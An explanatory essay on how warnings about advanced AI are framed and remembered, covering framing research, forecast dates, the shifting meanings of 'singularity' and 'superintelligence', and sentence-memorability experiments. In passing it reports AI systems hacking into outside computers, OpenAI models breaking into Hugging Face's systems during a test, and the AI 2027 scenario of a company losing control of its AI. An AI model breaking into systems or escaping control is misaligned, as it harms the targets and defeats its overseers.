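# Framing and memorability in public communication about advanced AI risk

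## Frames, slogans and forecasts

Public warnings about advanced AI appear in open letters, books, scenarios, interviews and advertisements. The most serious warnings are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of these concern superintelligence, a kind of AI not yet built that would far surpass the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

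People who warn about advanced AI usually hold a view that takes a page to state properly. They think that if companies build a certain kind of system by certain methods, there is a certain chance that some disaster will follow within some number of years. Few strangers will read a whole page, so the writer looks for a title, sentence or number that people will notice and pass on, and has to decide what to leave out. Researchers in communication, psychology and political science have studied these decisions for decades, mostly under the name of framing.

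### What a frame is

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gave a widely used definition of framing. In *Framing*, he wrote that to frame something is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and presented American support for the other side as the solution. A text need not do all four, and many sentences do none.

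The same exercise works on AI. A journalist who presents AI as a threat to jobs makes lost income the problem and employers the cause, so retraining or a new tax looks like the natural remedy. Another journalist writing about the same companies presents AI as a threat to human survival. The cause is then a race between laboratories, and retraining looks irrelevant.

Frames also work by leaving things out. Entman argues that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news covered a debate between going to war immediately and imposing sanctions first, with war probably following later. The news hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so that option could win few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Even a single term can carry a frame. Once a term such as "affirmative action", an example Entman takes from the sociologist William Gamson, has caught on, a speaker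 who uses a different one may lose credibility or not be understood.

Entman notes that salience depends on the ideas readers already have as well as on the wording, so the frame of a text doesn't fully determine what they think. An obscure remark that fits those ideas can matter more to readers than a headline that doesn't.

### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in *Science* in 1981. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia filled in short questionnaires in class. They had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes.

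One group of 152 people chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A separate group of 155 read the same story with different options. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

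But A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble, and the expected number of survivors is 200 under all four options. Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. A square-root curve illustrates this. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead, so saving 200 for certain is worth √200, about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8.2. People therefore prefer the certain option. The word "die" sets the reference point at nobody dead, so 400 certain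 deaths count as a loss of √400, which is 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of two-thirds of √600, about 16.3. People now prefer the gamble. The full theory, prospect theory, also adjusts the probabilities, but the curve alone is enough to produce the reversal.

This is equivalence framing, which means describing the same facts in different words. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's results bears more directly on warnings that begin with "if". In a second epidemic problem, they told respondents that lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a 10% probability. If it did, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. Overall, the choice was between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100. When the choice was stated that way, most people preferred the 10% chance of losing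 75. People given the two-stage version chose as if the virus were already known to carry the disease, preferring the gamble on 100 lives just as people did when the 75 deaths were certain.

These respondents were comparing programmes, and nobody asked them how likely the catastrophe was. The result therefore doesn't show that readers of a conditional warning forget the condition, though it is a good reason to check whether they do.

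### Why AI warnings mostly use emphasis framing

Emphasis framing means stressing one aspect of a matter over others. Entman cites a survey example from the political scientists Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, in which each version of a question about people with AIDS stressed one of two real considerations. A majority supported their rights when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

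A review cited by Brugman (2025) in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* found that about nine in ten frames tested in political framing experiments were emphasis frames and about one in ten were equivalence frames. Political speech also tends to use emphasis frames, because politicians and journalists seldom just restate one figure in two forms.

Equivalence framing is also hard to apply to AI risk because it needs a quantity that both versions can express. Tversky and Kahneman got one by telling students to assume that the estimates were exact, but nobody has an exact estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone with a personal p(doom), an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, could still restate a 10% chance of doom as a 90% chance of avoiding it. But a campaigner's larger choice is which topic to talk about, such as jobs,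 children, misinformation or extinction.

That changes what an experiment can show. In the disease problem, both groups had the same facts, so the reversal in their choices is an inconsistency. If a message about jobs moves people more than a message about extinction, there is no inconsistency, because the two groups read about different things and one subject may simply worry people more. Brugman reports that some scholars have wanted to give up on emphasis frames because their effects are hard to distinguish from those of merely bringing a topic to mind.

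Equivalence frames can convey different information, though. Brugman discusses Sher and McKenzie's objection that a speaker who says two-thirds of voters favour a policy, when she could have said one-third oppose it, has probably revealed her own opinion. Listeners who respond to that hint are using information. Emphasis experiments are also closer to what the public hears. They are the ones to look for when studying AI warnings, as long as their results are read as the combined effects of subject and wording.

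### The parts of a forecast

The claim that AI will overtake humans in 2027 is too incomplete for others to check. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has had to explain its dates publicly more than once, and its explanations are a good guide to what a complete forecast needs.

A forecast first needs a defined event. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate dates for separate milestones. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is more advanced than both. A headline about "human-level AI" could refer to either of the first two.

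A forecast needs both a period and a probability. A forecaster who names a year may mean the most likely year (the mode) or the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening (the median). Suppose she gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and the remaining 45% to later years or never. Her mode is 2027, her median falls in 2029, and she thinks it 70% likely that 2027 will end without the event. These three statements would make very different headlines, although they all describe the same forecast.

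Some forecasts give a clear date but no probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* analyzes one such forecast, a prediction about artificial general intelligence by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Some of the company's statements, with phrases like "we expect", sounded like they meant a probability above 50%, and others did not.

People who work on the same scenario can make different forecasts, and their forecasts can differ from their model's output. According to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, two members who had worked on the same scenario in April 2025 held different medians for artificial general intelligence at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland also put the arrival of a superhuman coder at 2030,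 when the group's model gave December 2028, because he thought the model might be leaving things out.

Even professional forecasters can easily lose track of the conditions attached to a forecast. In August 2026 the group admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. The group now says the dates hold if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so a treaty that delayed superintelligence to 2040 would not count against them.

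The last part is uncertainty, which includes both the spread of dates and how far forecasters trust their own method. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered his own figure to 60%.

### Slogans, and three texts that became well known

A slogan is a short phrase made to be repeated, which stands in for a longer claim. One can describe a slogan precisely by listing the parts of the forecast it leaves out. "The singularity", for example, leaves out which event is meant, and writers have used it for several.

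In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

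Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation long concerned about superintelligence, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that people can still prevent its creation.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a detailed story of the following few years in which a fictional company automates its own AI research and loses control of the resulting AI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which a slowdown leaves humans in control.

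The 2023 sentence gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen. That is probably why so many people could sign it, since someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both want it treated as a priority. The signatories endorsed a claim about priorities, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) almost immediately changed it to a claim about size, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

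The book's title keeps its "if", which is unusual in a slogan, but leaves out most of the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. A reader who knows only the title can't tell that, on their view, a different method might have a different outcome. Neither the title nor the full claim gives a date. On probability, Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they are not exaggerating for effect. People who share the worry disagree about whether a warning should lead with extinction at all, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that each camp also believes its own approach is the better publicity.

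The title "AI 2027" contains little more than a year. In November 2025, seven months after the scenario was published, the group behind it added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI at the time of publication and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

### Remembered, believed, acted on

Entman defines salience as making information "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable", and he presents the disease problem as proof that a frame affects what people notice, understand, remember and choose. The experiment shows less than that. Tversky and Kahneman recorded choices on a questionnaire. They did not test what anybody noticed or could recall a week later, and no lives depended on the answers. (For a related problem about money they did add real payoffs, and the pattern of choices was similar.)

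Warnings about AI have three outcomes that need separate evidence. One is whether people remember the message, meaning they can recognise or recall it afterwards. Memory experiments measure this directly. Retelling experiments, in which each person passes a message to the next, measure something close to it, which is how much of the message survives when people put it in their own words, and which parts.

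Survey experiments measure belief by randomly assigning people to read one text, another, or none, and then asking how likely or how serious they think the danger is. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the text caused it, at least for the few minutes before the questions. Campaign message tests often ask instead whether a message is convincing or whether people would support a law. Giving such an answer commits people to nothing and falls short of taking action.

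Action means giving money, calling a representative, joining a protest or changing a vote. Researchers can build small versions of these into an experiment, such as a real petition at the end of a survey. Otherwise they depend on records from outside the laboratory, where many things happen at once and it is hard to attribute an action to any one phrase. For example, many people bought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which its publisher lists as an instant *New York Times* bestseller, but sales figures can't separate buyers whom the title persuaded from those who already agreed with it or wanted to argue with it.

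## How "the singularity" came to mean several things

"The singularity" began as a remark about the pace of technology. By July 2026 the heads of large AI companies were saying that it had arrived. In between, people used the word for at least three different events. Most of them wrote down what they meant, so we can follow the changes closely.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word to human history. In 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how fast technology and daily life were changing. The acceleration seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's account of the remark does not mention intelligent machines.

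### An explosion, a horizon and a curve

The statistician I. J. Good didn't use the word "singularity", but in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. He thought it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

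Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made this into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the first such machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

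Although Good was issuing a warning, the abstract of his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. His list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use of the word in print to January 1983, in *Omni* magazine. He gave a fuller account at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. These could come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from people becoming closely linked to their computers, or from biologists improving the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after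 2030.

Vinge argued that such entities would speed up progress, including the creation of even more intelligent entities. He chose the word "singularity" for the effect this would have on forecasting. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said science fiction writers had run into it first, as "an opaque wall across the future". He still speculated about what lay beyond the wall, discussing human extinction as one possibility and drawing analogies with how people treat animals. Five years later, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with him, on an email list for futurists, whether humans could understand "posthumans" at all.

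The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a general audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". His evidence was a collection of growth curves. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation was doubling every decade, and the power of information technology about every year. Good had described machines that would leave people behind, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, so that civilisation would remain human even when most of its intelligence was no longer biological.

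Kurzweil is famous for predicting the singularity in 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he reached that date. He estimates the computing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world is then spending a trillion dollars a year on computers, enough for a billion $1,000 purchases, each year's new computers would together match all human brains. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which would make a year's new computers a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

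Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045 rather than the early 2030s because, he says, matching the human race once a year would not yet be a profound enough change. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not transform society if those of the mid-2040s would. His calculation gives a smooth curve with no distinct event in 2045, so the date depends on the threshold he chose.

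Journalists again presented the singularity as an event rather than a threshold. A 2006 review in the *Los Angeles Times* was headlined *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, although Kurzweil thought the merger had already begun with computerised brain implants. When *TIME* profiled him some years later, The Week told readers in *TIME's report on our robotic future* that "our species may become obsolete by 2045", but Kurzweil had written that superior machines would not mean the end of biological intelligence. Over a few retellings, his optimistic prediction of merger had turned into something close to a prediction of extinction.

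Kurzweil had also made a cut when he quoted Good's passage in his first chapter. He ended it with a full stop after "need ever make", leaving out the condition about keeping the machine under control, which Vinge had quoted in full.

### Three schools

By 2007 people were mixing these meanings often enough to annoy Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

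| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what such a mind will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
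| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds, in a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support each other but are logically distinct. Technology could keep accelerating without anyone building a mind smarter than a human one, and von Neumann may have meant only that kind of acceleration. A program could also begin to improve itself after computer hardware had stopped getting faster. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which needed new insight and would not be solved by Moore's Law, the steady improvement in computer chips. It also said it didn't know when the intelligence explosion would come. So although it used the same word as Kurzweil, it rejected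 most of the reasoning behind the date he predicted.

The strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong event horizon view, the forecast is hopeless because no one can outguess a superior mind. On the strong explosion view, it will be much too low because progress will by then run at the speed of transistors. These two views also conflict with each other, since predicting that intelligence will surge to its physical limits means predicting what lies beyond the horizon, which the strong event horizon view rules out.

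The strong explosion claim also depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement is followed by 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the series adds up to ten improvements before it dies out. If the average is 1.1, the series grows without limit. Good's argument requires the second case, but his often-quoted passage gives no reason to expect it, since a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't settle how much harder the next step will be.

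Yudkowsky's scheme separates the three schools more cleanly than the texts do. Near the beginning of his 1993 talk, Vinge calls superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity", and he later describes the "intellectual runaway", which is Good's idea, in the same words. He also bases his dates on trends in computer hardware, as Kurzweil does. Since that one talk already contained all three schools, careless readers can't be the only cause of the later confusion.

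Yudkowsky did blame readers for a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism. He imagined someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, misses all three theses, and concludes that some "crazy nerds" expect an enormous, unspecified event and that the idea is "geek religion".

### What the black hole adds

The word also evokes the physics of black holes. A black hole's gravity is so strong that nothing inside a boundary called the event horizon can escape, not even light. At the centre is the singularity, where, as Stephen Hawking put it, the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down. In *The Singularity*, Stewart Brand (1999), a writer who helped to found the Long Now Foundation, asked why futurists found the comparison so compelling. He thought it captured well how people can't see past a certain point and feel an increasing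 pull as they approach it.

Infinity is one of the misleading parts of the comparison. A quantity that doubles every year gets very large but is finite on every date, as Kurzweil admits of his own curves. A true singularity would require the doublings to speed up. If one generation of machines took two years to design, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. No real design process could keep that up, because the machines would eventually have to do the work in no time.

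An exponential curve also has no special point. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive, but the knee's position depends on the scale of the axes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same objection in August 2026 in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He said that things look impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from anywhere on such a curve. People's sense that they are at a turning point is therefore poor evidence that they have reached one.

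The metaphor also suggests that the outcome is beyond human control, because nobody who has crossed an event horizon can turn back. Vinge did believe something like this. He wrote that the singularity would happen if it could, even if every government feared it, because automation gives too great an advantage to whoever has it first. People can dispute that argument about competition, but the metaphor suggests the same conclusion without including the argument. Brand used the same metaphor, but hoped that people would "dodge it or finesse it" with the help of early warnings.

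The word is an incomplete frame because it suggests that something enormous is coming, but not who is causing it, whether it is good or what to do. Kurzweil called his singularity neither utopian nor dystopian, and both hopeful and frightened people have used the word as it is. Brand thought that it still changes behaviour. He wrote that people who treat the coming decades as "not just unknown, but unknowable" start to admire haste, and that conduct that once looked reckless begins to look decisive. He offered this hypothesis as an observation and did not measure the effect.

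### A change of name

The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, officially because of a business deal (MIRI, 2013). In December 2012 it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations.

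The institute did market research before choosing a new name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's work may change. The institute picked "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" partly because the name reveals so little. It also said the name suited its move towards technical research.

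MIRI said it dropped its old name because of brand confusion with Singularity University, and its remarks about partisan-sounding names explain only how it picked the new one. Without Singularity University, the institute might well have kept the word "singularity". Some people did object to the word itself. When Kurzweil announced Singularity University, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov complained that three competing schools had left "singularity" with no useful meaning, according to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, objected to a term "used confusedly in many disparate senses".

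### The singularity is declared open

The heads of AI companies brought the word back into the news. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote that AI was already past the event horizon. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained* (2026), notes that Altman was fairly careful about the mechanism. He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, and distinguished this from an AI updating its own code entirely by itself. Altman took his image from Vinge and an early-stage version of his mechanism from Good, but "gentle" suggests a gradual transition that people get used to as it happens, which is closer to Kurzweil's smooth curve.

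On 20 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. His metaphor placed the singularity in the future, but he did not say when it would come or which of the term's older meanings he intended.

Elon Musk was less cautious, posting on X on 22 July 2026, "We are in the Singularity". Live Science reports that he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. The older definitions use different criteria. Good required a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual and then designs its successor. Vinge's test was whether people can still predict events, and Kurzweil's was whether human life has changed irreversibly.

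Altman followed on a podcast released three days later, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He said it was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". He also described it as part of one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. This use of the word is defensible in Kurzweil's sense, a period of transformation without a sharp beginning. It is almost a contradiction in Vinge's sense, a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, because Altman was predicting a hugely positive outcome.

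Altman did not define the singularity, so journalists supplied their own definitions. ABC News explained it as the point at which AI can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement, and Live Science described it as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's progress. Readers therefore got a different account of Altman's claim from each outlet.

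Business Insider asked several researchers for their views that July, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he didn't believe the threshold had been crossed and didn't think Altman really believed it either. A month earlier, Altman had suggested that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell assumes Good's meaning, in which machines take over the work of improving machines. This is the easiest meaning to test, because a company can check how much of its research still depends on people.

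Bostrom took the black hole more literally. He said that someone falling into one can cross the event horizon without noticing anything, and that people might likewise be unable to tell from the inside when they had entered the singularity. The physics is correct, at least for a very large black hole. But the comparison makes his claim about the singularity hard to check, since one would expect to find that "everything still seems the same as before" whether or not people had entered it. Bostrom was more definite about self-improvement. As of July 2026, he saw only its "first stirrings", because AI systems could not yet learn continually from experience.

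In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written at the end of July 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by the term. He went through the older definitions and concluded that AI met none of them. People could still switch it off, so it was not beyond human control. They had not merged with machines, as Kurzweil's version requires, and in Marcus's view they could still see some way into the future. For Good's version he used a list of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count AI could do no more than two that month. The count applies only to that month, but his complaint about definitions doesn't depend on it and is the stronger half of his reply.

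James Barrat, an author who has warned about AI for years, agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived, but he used the word for a disaster, while Altman used it for the best thing that had ever happened. Barrat told Business Insider that AI had "slipped from our control", and cited an incident earlier that month in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

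The declarations continued in October 2026, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. By then Jedlička (2026) had given the word another sense in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which proposed the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause by expecting the technological singularity.

### "Superintelligence" goes the same way

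Bostrom's preferred term, "superintelligence", also had a long history. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traced it through the *Oxford English Dictionary* and newspaper archives. In 1822 it referred to God. By 1839 it could mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and from about 1876 it could mean great intellectual power. The earliest use Nerlich found in English-language news is from 1977, in a review of a science fiction novel about a self-aware computer. Use in books rose sharply from around 2014, when Bostrom's book appeared, and news coverage rose almost vertically from around 2022, probably because of ChatGPT.

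Bostrom used the word in the narrow sense that people who warn about AI still give it. His definition is very demanding, requiring superiority to humans even in general wisdom and social skills.

On 29 September 2026, an American executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" where they had previously said "artificial intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the official term covers every system the law already counted as AI, including many that are much less capable than a human expert.

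Two months later, people in the industry were still using the narrow sense. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that AI leaders were arguing over whether humanity should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge. The debate makes sense only if superintelligence means AI that could outthink the people who hand over the power. As the government uses the term, agencies have been using Super Intelligence for years, and banning it would mean banning a great deal of ordinary software.

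Documents like these are good evidence that a word's meaning has drifted, but much weaker evidence of how the word affects audiences. The text of an executive order can't show whether Americans who read "Super Intelligence" in a government notice will worry less about superintelligence in the other sense. The history of "the singularity" also doesn't settle whether vagueness helped the word spread or resulted from its spread. The word is clearly portable, meaning that people can easily use it outside its original setting, since it was used at a NASA symposium, in a bestseller and on a podcast. But only an experiment could show how it affects readers. Counting how often it appears in print can't show this, because a writer who repeats a word may be mocking it.

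## Memory experiments: which sentences and ideas stick

Researchers have measured memorability, meaning how likely people are to recognise or recall an item later, for film lines, six-word sentences, photographs and imaginary creatures. None of these experiments used warnings about AI. Most found that distinctive items are more memorable. A sentence is distinctive if its words or meaning are unlike those of other sentences. Researchers disagree about whether a sentence's distinctiveness is fixed or depends on what people read alongside it.

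### Film lines

People may remember a famous line because of who said it or what was happening at the time, so it is hard to study the effect of wording alone. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) dealt with this by comparing pairs of sentences from about 1,000 film scripts. One sentence in each pair was listed by IMDb users as a memorable quote. The other was unlisted, but had the same speaker and number of words, and came from as near as possible in the script. There were about 2,200 pairs, and the two sentences were typically only five of that character's lines apart.

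They first checked whether people could identify the listed quote from the words alone. Six people each looked at 11 or 12 pairs from films they had not seen, and on average they chose correctly 78% of the time. In one pair from the main collection, taken from *Jackie Brown*, most people would probably pick "Half a million dollars will always be missed" over "I know the type, trust me on this".

To measure distinctiveness, the researchers used a language model much simpler than those behind today's chatbots: a table of how often each word, or each run of two or three words, appeared in American newspaper text from 1961. They converted the counts into probabilities, reserving a little for words that never appeared. They then multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a sentence to get its likelihood, and counted less likely sentences as more distinctive. Suppose "goes" is one word in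 5,000 and "perishes" is one in 500,000. Replacing "goes" with "perishes" would make a sentence 100 times less likely. Longer sentences nearly always come out less likely because there are more fractions to multiply, so only sentences of the same length can be meaningfully compared.

Memorable lines tend to put unusual words into ordinary sentence patterns. The listed quote was the more distinctive one in 61% of pairs when the model counted single words, and in 59% and 60% when it counted runs of two and three. When parts of speech, such as noun or verb, replaced the words, the listed quote was the more unusual one in only 44% of pairs, and longer runs showed no clear difference between the two quotes.

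The listed quotes also tend to depend less on their original context. Third-person pronouns such as "he" and "it" usually refer to something mentioned earlier, so a line with fewer of them should be easier to reuse elsewhere. Among pairs that differed in the number of these pronouns, the listed quote had fewer in 64%. Among pairs that differed on each of the following features, it had more uses of "a" or "an" in 57%, fewer past-tense verbs in 58% and more present-tense verbs in 55%.

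Always choosing the more distinctive line in a pair would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Over 2,200 pairs that difference is reliable, but distinctiveness is a poor guide to any single sentence. A program that combined all the measures with resemblance to advertising slogans reached 64%. About 11,300 people later took an online version of the test and averaged 72%, which suggests that readers notice something in the wording that the measures miss. An IMDb listing is also not a memory test, since users may list a line because it is funny or because they have already seen other people quote it.

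The results apply only weakly to slogans. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues checked whether 431 advertising slogans looked more like the listed quotes or the unlisted ones. Judged by single words, 56% looked more like the listed quotes. Judged by runs of two or three words, about 52% did, which is not meaningfully different from half. The grammatical resemblance was stronger. Judged by single parts of speech, 73% of the slogans looked more like the listed quotes, but so did 68% of ordinary newspaper sentences.

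### Sentences with unusual meanings

In *Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence memorability*, MIT cognitive scientists Clark, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) showed 500 native English speakers a stream of six-word sentences and had them press a button whenever they remembered one from earlier. The researchers took 2,500 sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and film dialogue, and each person saw about 1,000 of them, according to the McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others*. A sentence's score was the share of responses to it that were correct, which included both spotting a repeat and not mistaking a new sentence for one. Pressing the button at random half the time would give an average score of 0.5.

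*To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the scores. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98, "The weather was warm and dry" scored 0.79, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56, hardly more than chance.

The researchers explain these differences by what they call noisy representation. They propose that people store something close to a sentence's meaning, rather than an exact copy, and that this memory gets less exact with time. When a sentence comes up, people judge how familiar it seems. Many sentences mean roughly the same as "We want to make it better", so a slightly blurred memory of it could be a memory of any of them. People then miss the repeat, or think they have seen a sentence that is new. Hardly any other sentence is about tanning with olive oil, so even a blurred memory of that one is hard to confuse with anything else.

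To test this, the researchers needed a measure of how many other sentences have a similar meaning. They used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Sentences with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The researchers compared each sentence with a large sample of others and averaged the cosine distance, which is 0 for two arrows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. In the memory test, people remembered sentences with a higher average distance better and responded to them faster.

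In Clark and colleagues' statistical model, a sentence's individual words and its overall meaning were about equally important to how memorable it was, with effects of 0.33 and 0.31. The researchers estimated how memorable the words were from an earlier experiment on single words. Meaning mattered most when the words were forgettable, and an earlier summary of the work is titled *Context-sensitive features predict sentence memorability in the absence of memorable words*. These results are less one-sided than the public account from MIT's McGovern Institute, which said that meaning mattered more than any other trait.

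In the experiment on single words, people remembered words with one meaning and few synonyms, such as "pineapple", better than words like "light" and "happy". A writer who wants a memorable sentence can therefore use an unusual word or combine plain words into an unusual meaning, as in "Every cloud has a blue lining!"

Writers usually choose sentences by instinct, which is a weak guide to what readers will remember. *To Words and Beyond* reports a correlation of only 0.24 between people's ratings of how memorable a sentence is and its measured memorability, so the ratings account for about 6% of the differences between sentences. The distinctiveness of a sentence's meaning and the memorability and frequency of its words together accounted for 32%. An earlier study of photographs found a negative correlation between people's ratings and measured memorability. Ratings from GPT-4o mini and two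 open models were essentially unrelated to the measured scores for sentences until the researchers trained the models on 625 sentences with known scores.

### The surrounding set

Simpson, Wixted and Brady (2026) argue in *Memorability as An Emergent Property* that how memorable an item is depends on the other items people see. Researchers have often treated memorability as a fixed property of the item itself.

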